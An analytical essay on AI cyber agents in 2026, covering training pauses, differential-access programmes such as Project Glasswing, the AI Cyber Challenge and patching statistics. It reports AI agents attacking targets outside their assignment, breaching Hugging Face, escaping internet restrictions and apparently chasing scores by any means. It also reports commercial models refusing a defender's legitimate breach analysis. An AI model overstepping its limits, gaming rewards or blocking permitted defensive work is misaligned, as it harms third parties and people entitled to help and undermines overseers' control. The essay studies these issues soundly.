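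The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* notes Amodei's acknowledgement that there had been earlier incidents, and that OpenAI was not the only company involved. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests since April, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Homeland Security News Wire reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a public website, and the Associated Press reported that they had probed American government sites over the summer. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

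Poor test design caused some of this harm. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations for its first three break-ins, and better containment would have prevented at least some of the harm without anyone giving up agents. But developers have to contain each new generation of agents, and the next will be better at escaping.

Simulations suggest the tendency isn't confined to a few accidents. AISI reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off for the Astra test, so the public version may well behave better. The comparison also mixes willingness with skill, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in about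 a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. Astra would then be much better at attacking than Sol but no more inclined to do it. That distinction makes little difference to a victim, but it matters for withholding, which is supposed to remove bad habits.

Long-horizon training may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, which looks like what critics of outcome rewards predicted, with agents pursuing a high score by any available means. Kokotajlo thinks the AI was probably fixated on scoring highly, though he stresses that nobody can see what goals these systems really have. Proving that the training was to blame would require comparing two models that differ only in that training, and the incidents don't include such a pair.

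He is more worried about future training. Today's training tasks usually end in a grade after a day or less, so cheating serves a small goal. He expects developers to move on to larger goals, such as a company's annual profit, and the failures to grow with them. He thinks developers are more likely than not to lose control of AI at the current pace. Someone who shares that view will accept giving up a very large benefit.

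The harm belongs in the calculation alongside the benefit:

net cost of withholding = forgone benefit − (harm from the agents − harm from the substitutes)

In the invented security example from earlier, defenders without agents fixed 500 fewer flaws over two years. Suppose those flaws led to five extra break-ins, but agents would have caused four more break-ins than their substitutes did. Withholding agents would then have led to one more break-in overall. If agents would have caused only one more than the substitutes, the net increase would be four. Real incidents so far are too few, and too often a product of testing, for a reliable estimate.

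Some harm would also be hard to undo. *The Closing Window* rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a developer who waits can still train the model later. This is a good argument for waiting when the danger is uncertain. In medicine, however, waiting can also lead to irreversible harm, because patients may die during the delay.

### The training pauses of 2026

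OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause, after the Hugging Face attack, in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. By mid-September it had resumed training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

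In a second, broader pause in late September, OpenAI stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Agents were doing research tasks at OpenAI in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available in November, so at least part of the work had evidently restarted within weeks.

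Nobody seems to have reported a loss to science or cyber defence from any of these pauses. Existing models stayed in service, and analysts told the Los Angeles Times that they would in a wider pause too. One of the analysts, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown", although he was talking about the growth of AI companies. Investors were more nervous. On the Monday after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6%. SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, on a day when OpenAI had also ruled out a stock-market listing for the year.

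It would be a mistake to conclude that years of restraint would be as painless. On the first day of a pause, the frozen models are as good as the newest ones would have been. The gap opens gradually. If it widens by a constant amount k each year, the total loss after T years is

loss = ½ × k × T²

A five-year halt is 130 times as long as a two-week one, but by this formula the loss is about 17,000 times as large, so a loss that nobody notices after two weeks could be serious after five years. The true curve might be flatter, if progress slows anyway, or steeper, if agents help to build better agents. Other developers also carried on during most of these weeks, so customers could switch. A drug candidate that nobody found in August 2026 would not be missed in the clinic until the 2030s.

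The pauses are no better evidence that restraint works. OpenAI's agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, less than a month after the company restarted its largest run.

Slowing progress would keep k smaller than stopping it would. In Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He means a speed limit on self-improving AI that rival powers also accept. Withholding agents indefinitely would be much stricter, and his argument doesn't cover it.

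### Turning a predictor back into an agent

A further objection is that people could easily undo the restraint. A programmer can write a short program that queries a model for the step that would best serve some goal, carries out that step, feeds back the result and repeats. Together, the program and the model pursue a goal, even though the model only answers questions. If someone connected Scientist AI to a laboratory robot in this way and let the program run whichever experiment ranked highest, the result would be a research agent.

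Supporters of restraint have trouble showing both that withholding long-horizon training sacrifices little and that it keeps capable agents out of the world. The more of that training's benefit scaffolds can recover, the less is lost by withholding it, but the more capable the remaining agents are. The gains AISI measured from scaffolds on software problems suggest that scaffolds can supply quite a lot of the benefit. Those gains don't settle how much, because the models inside the scaffolds had their own training.

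The best reply is that usefulness and danger may have different sources. A scaffolded model could be useful because it knows a great deal and the program keeps it working. Much of the danger might come from habits learned from training on final results, and a model without that training would have had less chance to learn them. Each step would also pass through ordinary code, where a person could read and stop it. Bengio and his colleagues expect that agency might emerge unintentionally, and their plan includes safeguards against it.

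I think this reply is reasonable for careful users, but it has two gaps. A model with no bad habits may still propose a harmful method when a user asks for the most effective way to reach a goal, because that method would work. A malicious user would also delete the approval step.

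## The case for building the agents and giving them to defenders first

A third group accepts that the agents are dangerous but thinks defenders need them. It favours differential access, in which developers train the agents and let defenders use them first. Anthropic and OpenAI have run programmes of this kind since early 2026.

### A head start

When one company trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, others usually match it some months later. Until then, the first company decides who can use the model. If it sells the model to everyone, attackers and defenders get it at the same time. If it keeps the model to itself, defenders will have gained nothing by the time a less careful company catches up. Supporters of differential access would first give access to people who maintain important software, so that they can fix the worst flaws before attackers can find them.

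Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

Defenders can't use all of that time for searching, because repairs are slow. If defenders have a head start of L days and find a flaw on day d, they close it everywhere in time only if

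d + v + p + u ≤ L

where v is the time to verify the flaw, p the time to write a patch and u the time until the slowest users install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. Suppose verification takes 30 days and the slowest users take 90 to install the patch. With a head start of 180 days, only flaws found in the first 46 are closed everywhere in time. Later finds still protect people who update quickly. Cutting a month from verification or installation helps as much as another month's lead over rivals.

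The idea is older than these programmes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted developers to favour technologies that help defence more than attack, instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI and hacking in *Asymmetry by Design*. It proposed promoting access to low-risk abilities, managing access to riskier ones and denying access to the most dangerous by default, though defenders would have priority even for those. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) uses Buterin's phrase for the company's strategy. But Buterin also wanted to avoid concentrating power, and these programmes leave a few companies to decide who gets the best tools.

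### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because it considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found nearly all the flaws in its early tests without human steering. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source software, and agreed to share what they learned where possible.

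Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. A scan that reads 10 million tokens of code and writes 1 million would cost $375. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that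 NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, but The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* says ENISA was still negotiating terms.

In August, Anthropic began sharing the results of a newer model, Mythos 5, more widely than the model itself. Its Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. According to SecurityWeek, they receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

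On 6 October, Anthropic expanded a separate scheme for verified security workers and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
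| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. The two higher tiers require background checks, and Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic keeps most members' data to look for misuse, and it bans extortion and physical damage at every tier. It divides access to its newest models in the same way. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 went to all paying customers in November, while the unguarded version, Mythos 5.2, went only to vetted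 groups.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI set out to admit many more people. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Users could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, the programmer Willison (2026) notes. In April the company announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It didn't think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to rely instead on objective checks that it could increasingly automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview. Users still had to apply separately for OpenAI's strongest cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could look for flaws in software without seeing the source code.

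Identity matters because a request often looks the same whoever sends it. A security team testing a patch may ask for the same working exploit as a criminal planning a break-in. OpenAI uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous-looking requests, and relaxes them for verified users. Suppose 1% of a million applicants are attackers, and the checks admit 95% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers. About 1,000 attackers would get in, making up about 0.1% of the people admitted. That share is low enough to make it reasonable to allow verified users more, but because some attackers still get in, OpenAI also monitors use and limits what each level of access permits.

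OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the levels of access as they stood in May. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with looser safeguards, so that it will help them analyse malicious software or test a patch. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised test attacks. OpenAI trained the first version of that model mainly to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be much more capable. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI made the model more permissive and more capable in June, and it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

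OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and in September the company said it would expand access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

### Who counts as a defender

In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, which is one in a thousand even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, which is easier for a bank than for two volunteer maintainers.

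However, people can benefit from the model without using it themselves. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village clinic gets the fix with its next update. It therefore makes sense to choose organisations whose code millions of people rely on to receive the model first. But the clinic may also use an appointment system that a local firm wrote ten years ago, and no Glasswing partner is likely to check it. Cheaper attacks could make such neglected software a worthwhile target. Anthropic lets approved security companies use its models on behalf of customers, which would help the clinic if it could afford to hire one.

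Volunteer maintainers have a stronger claim, because so many people depend on their code. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, argues that they must get the tools for free and warns against leaving security "in the hands of the few with the cash and the headcount". Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner. Since October, maintainers have been able to apply as individuals for Defense Access, but not for the tiers that permit exploit development.

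Time may be a bigger problem for maintainers than access. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed longer to write patches. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) describes how curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By November, 19 of the 34 reports in one analysis had turned out not to be security flaws, 6 were minor and 9 awaited a decision. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, also credits Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that the project fixed in October. The reports are useful, but reviewing them all takes time. In October, Anthropic introduced an opt-in scanning service for maintainers.

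Governments also influence who gets access. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had found a way round Fable's cyber safeguards. Defenders whose plans depend on a restricted model can therefore lose it because of somebody else's mistake.

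### How Hugging Face ended up with a Chinese model

The breach of Hugging Face showed what can happen to a defender who hasn't joined one of these programmes. OpenAI's agents attacked the company from 9 to 13 July (dates from Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, to work out what the intruder had done and which passwords and other credentials it had reached.

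Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for its investigation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A later Hugging Face report named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

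The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and kept the attack data and credentials inside the company. The Australian Computer Society credits GLM-5.2 with containing the agents, but Hugging Face says it used the model for the analysis.

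When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been running with reduced refusals for a test. The attacker had therefore faced fewer restrictions than the defender. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said they let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". ACS reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and 50 other firms later formed an alliance to promote open models for defence.

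Hugging Face's official conclusion was more modest. The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The facts support this view better than Sacks's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI already had programmes for verified defenders, and enrolling earlier might have prevented many of the refusals. Applying during an attack would be risky, because even Anthropic's current two-day target is a long time when an attack lasts five days. Anthropic also warns that approved users will still meet some refusals.

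The defenders also did not need the most advanced model for this job. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government testing centre CAISI, rates GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model from February. However, reading a log is probably easier than finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software, so this is weak evidence about the value of Mythos for finding flaws.

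Z.ai soon tried a brief form of differential access itself. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), in August it judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights. Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. But two weeks is only about the average time needed to develop a patch for one serious flaw, not counting the time users take to install it.

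### Unpublished data and public models

Outsiders have found it hard to judge how much the head start achieves. Soon after Anthropic's progress report appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic explains that developers conventionally get 90 days after a discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before the details become public. Earlier publication would help attackers.

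This is a good reason to keep quiet about a particular unfixed flaw, but a weaker one for publishing totals that outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings, but in November Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patches. Schneier's complaint therefore still has some merit.

Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers pointed out that he can't establish this without the missing data either. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, by the head of the security company Intruder, says restricting such models "is not a practical safeguard". An Intruder researcher had used publicly available models to build an automated system that found a serious, previously unknown flaw in WordPress software. Axios reports that researchers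 can already find many of the same flaws without Mythos.

Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are less effective at exploiting what they find. Mozilla reported finding more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, though in a different version of Firefox. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, challenges doubters to find new flaws of similar severity with similar time and budget, instead of rediscovering the ones Mythos found.

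His condition matters because knowing where to look makes the job much easier. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 files contain a serious flaw, and an older model flags 90% of flawed files and 5% of sound ones. If a tester shows it only the ten flawed files, it finds nine and seems very accurate. If the tester shows it the whole program, it finds the same nine but also wrongly flags about 500 sound files. An expert might still find the model useful, as Intruder did, but would have to check far more files.

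Restricting a model delays access only to abilities that public models lack. If Schneier is right, the head start gives defenders little, but the people left out don't lose much either. If Mythos is much better than public models, the head start helps defenders a lot, and the people left out lose a lot. So critics can't consistently claim both that restriction achieves nothing and that it leaves small defenders helpless.

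### Whether success would justify the training

Supporters of differential access agree with opponents of withholding that attackers will get capable agents and that defenders need them too. They also agree with supporters of restraint that some abilities are too dangerous to release to everyone and that society needs time to prepare, but disagree with them over whether control should begin before or after training.

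One of the models that helped break into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No customer could use it, so deciding which customers to admit could not have prevented its part in the breach.

The argument is also weaker for biology than for software. A patch can reach millions of computers within days, but a vaccine needs trials and factories, so a six-month head start would achieve much less against a new disease. Vetting could still let scientists use research agents while excluding people likely to misuse them, so medicine might lose little.

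Suppose the programmes work as well as their supporters hope. That would show that once a dangerous model exists, lending it to defenders is better than releasing it to everyone. Zvi's support for Glasswing is conditional in the same way: he was happy with the plan "given the capabilities involved exist". Whether developers should have created those capabilities is a different question, and the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Here are some invented numbers of serious break-ins per year:

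- Nobody trains the agents: 100
- Developers train them and release them to everyone: 300
- Developers train them and give them to defenders first: 150

The programme leads to 150 fewer break-ins a year than open release, but 50 more than if nobody had trained the agents. Its organisers could truthfully call it a success by citing the first comparison. If a rival would otherwise have trained the agents and released them to everyone, the right comparison is with the 300 break-ins under open release, and training them first was worthwhile as far as break-ins go. Defenders fix the same number of flaws whether or not a rival would have done this, so we can't use that number to decide which comparison is right.

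That number may also overstate the benefit. The OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years and, without agents to find it, might have gone unnoticed for another 27. In that case, fixing it would have prevented no attacks. Some of the protection that security agents provide is against other security agents. The Decoder similarly points out that Anthropic in effect sells protection against attacks by the kind of model it builds.

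## What autonomous systems for finding and patching flaws have achieved

DARPA tried to automate cyber defence long before language models could help. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, teams built programs that, without human help, attacked and defended software written for the contest.

The AI Cyber Challenge followed in 2023 and used real open-source programs. It remains an unusually good test of security agents, because the organisers planted most of the flaws and seven systems faced the same tasks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has since found far more flaws, but nobody knows how many it missed.

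### The AI Cyber Challenge

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the contest from the organisers' records, the teams' code and discussions with every finalist. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. For about 143 hours, their systems worked without human help on 53 projects that the organisers had built from real programs in C and Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Only 48 projects counted, because five lacked the small test programs that the systems needed. In 16 of the 48, a system had to search a whole program for flaws. In the other 32, it had to judge whether a recent change to the code was safe.

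The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that no language model could have memorised the answers. They awarded points according to how much of a developer's time each result would save:

- **Proof of a flaw**, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave: 1 to 2 points
- **Patch** that removes the flaw and leaves the program working: 3 to 6 points
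- **Verdict** on whether another tool's warning is real: 0.5 to 1 point
- **Bundle** that links the proof, patch or warning for one flaw: up to 7 points, or a loss of up to 7 if any link is wrong

For the first three, an immediate answer earned the higher number and a last-minute one earned half as much. The organisers also reduced a team's points on each project if many of its submissions were wrong. The reduction was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a simple formula, where r is the share of correct submissions:

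multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

In the contest, a team whose reports were right half the time kept 94% of its points. A volunteer maintainer given the same mix of reports would waste about half of their reviewing time, so the contest's scoring was much more lenient on false alarms than real maintainers can be.

### From an altered photo to a tested patch

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, won. The team combined many methods instead of looking for the best one. Suppose a library that opens photos goes wrong when a caption is too long. Atlantis would look for the flaw and repair it roughly like this:

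1. It starts with sample photos that the team collected from public databases before the contest.
2. It *fuzzes* the library, which means running it again and again on slightly altered photos. When a photo makes the library run code it hasn't run before, Atlantis keeps that photo and alters it further. Extra checks in the test version stop the library as soon as it misuses memory.
3. Random alterations rarely produce a valid file in a complicated format, so fuzzing often gets stuck. A language model reads the code and writes a short Python program that generates suitable photos for the fuzzer.
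4. Meanwhile, language models and conventional analysis tools list suspicious places in the code. One agent looks for a photo that makes the library reach such a place, and another for a photo that sets off the flaw. Their failures go to the fuzzer too, since a small alteration may turn a near miss into a crash.
5. When the library crashes, Atlantis compares the crash with earlier ones to avoid reporting the same flaw twice. It then submits the photo as proof.
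6. An agent works out the cause, and up to eight patching agents of different designs try to fix it. Atlantis rebuilds the library with each patch, checks that the photo no longer crashes it, and runs the project's own tests. It stops when a patch passes.
7. Before submitting the patch, Atlantis tries more of the crashing photos it has found. A language model also judges whether the patch deals with the cause or only hides the crash.

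The other finalists followed a similar sequence but relied on language models to different degrees. Trail of Bits, which came second, used mid-tier models for small, well-defined parts of the process, while Theori, which came third, let agents run most of it.

### Fifty-four flaws out of 63

The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws, which put the rates at 77% and 61%, but the organisers later established that there were only 63, according to a correction in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues also count 63. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but it is the share of all planted flaws. The 43 patched flaws equal 80% of the 54 found.

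A flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so anyone running only one system should expect it to find fewer. The results were still much better than at the semifinal a year earlier, when the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. They worked later and from the full contest database, which may explain their higher numbers. Both counts are good evidence that the systems can do useful work, because nobody designed these flaws for a contest.

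The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, at a cost of about $152 per competition task. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which can range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But companies pay bounties for real flaws, while DARPA's figure is an average over tasks, whether or not a flaw was found. The $152 also can't include the prize money, because the $8.5 million won by the top three teams would exceed $152 a task unless there had been at least 56,000 tasks or so. The figure probably covers only computing and the use of language models, which would leave out the wages of the people who spent two years building the systems, the organisers' work in preparing the programs, and the time maintainers need to check the results.

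### What simpler tools found in the same programs

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer, without language models, on the programs from the contest. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that it missed, often because triggering the flaw required an input in a complicated format or because a model could identify the flaw by analysing a recent change to the code.

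Measured against this substitute, the fuzzer, the forgone benefit is 20 planted flaws, the difference between the finalists' 54 and the fuzzer's 34. The true difference is probably larger, because the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the parts of each program that contained flaws, and it did not have to deal with the contest's practical problems.

Patching was harder to automate well. The researchers gave proofs of the flaws to a contest-era version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. It wrote patches that passed every automatic test for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts judged 20 of those patches wrong. A simpler patching agent wrote patches that passed the tests for 57 flaws, but 26 of them were wrong. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. In one image library, a patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which the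 project's tests didn't check. The more accurate finalists had a lower error rate, partly because they tested each patch against several proofs, but 16% to 21% of their patches were still wrong.

A project that installed such patches automatically would therefore replace some security flaws with other bugs, or its developers would believe they had fixed flaws that were still there. Someone who understands the program has to read each patch, and reviewers' time becomes very scarce once agents find thousands of flaws.

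### Why Team Atlanta won by so much

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether each system kept working for the whole 143 hours.

Trail of Bits and Theori competed well in the early phases and then almost stopped scoring. The likely reason is Wireshark, a network traffic analyser whose compiled files took up about a terabyte and may have filled their disks. Another finalist, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on its main scheduling computer and produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Atlantis silently failed on every task from one Java program but still scored in all seven phases.

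Accuracy mattered too. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before deductions, but lost 16.3 for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 behind.

The scores are a poor guide to how good each team's methods were, because a system that breaks down on the third day earns no points for a flaw it could have found on the fifth. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only the ordinary fuzzer and the basic patching agents would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout. Much of the difference between strong and weak results came from ordinary engineering, which developers could keep improving even if they withheld agents.

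### After the competition

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. That is an average of $10,000 per flaw, about 66 times the cost of a competition task. The prize money doesn't measure what the teams spent, but they did have more to do than in the contest, because they had to work with maintainers and write readable reports instead of feeding data to a scoring program.

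Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to use the systems. Some don't understand how the technology would work with their equipment, some think their own security staff are sufficient, and others can't get permission. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations. In a project with the American health department, Trail of Bits made more progress with medical devices, but had to build an entirely new system. The software in these devices usually comes as machine code, which is harder for language models to read than the source code used in the contest.

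All seven teams published their systems, but hardly anyone else could run them. More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues found that most of the code still depended on cloud services the organisers had shut down. One system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each team had also built its own software for tasks such as tracking spending on language models. The methods within each system depended so heavily on one another that nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent.

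OSS-CRS, the framework that Chin and colleagues built in response, runs such systems on a user's own computers. It gives them a standard way to exchange proofs and patches, and cuts off access to language models when a system reaches its spending limit, because an uncontrolled run can cost more than $1,000 an hour. It accepts any of the 1,000 or more programs already set up for Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz. The researchers adapted Atlantis to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 programs, including three high-severity bugs. The trial was small, but it shows that the method can work without the contest's cloud.

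### What Glasswing had found by May

Anthropic has scanned open-source code on a much larger scale. By 22 May 2026 it had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, in addition to the scanning that Glasswing's partners did on their own software. Anthropic reported these results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
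| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those checked, real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. If the unchecked candidates turn out like the 1,752 that were checked, the full set of 6,202 contains nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. One flaw the model found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

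Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some of the 530 are not among the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for findings that nobody had checked. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Critics sometimes divide the number of patches by the number of candidates, which makes the project look almost useless. But maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. Of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, they had patched 14%. That is still low, and Anthropic gave three reasons:

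- Most of the reports were recent, so maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days.
- Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches.
- Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and Anthropic was adding to the pile.

### Five months later

If the first reason had been the main one, patching should have sped up over the summer as the early reports passed 90 days. The best comparison uses the totals for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded them for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest available totals, for 2 November.

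| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, so some of the early reports did only need time. But the pace of patching did not increase. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches around the end of August. The average was about 3.4 patches a day before then and 3.1 a day afterwards, while reports kept arriving much faster. The steady pace suggests that maintainers have limited time for repairs, which was Anthropic's third reason. At three patches a day, patching the flaws in the remaining reports would take about four years.

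But many of those reports won't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false positives. Others are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the total for reported flaws fell between October and November because the company found that many of its findings described the same bug. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites Garrity's count of the company's public ledger, in which 1,654 of 7,349 entries were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the total.

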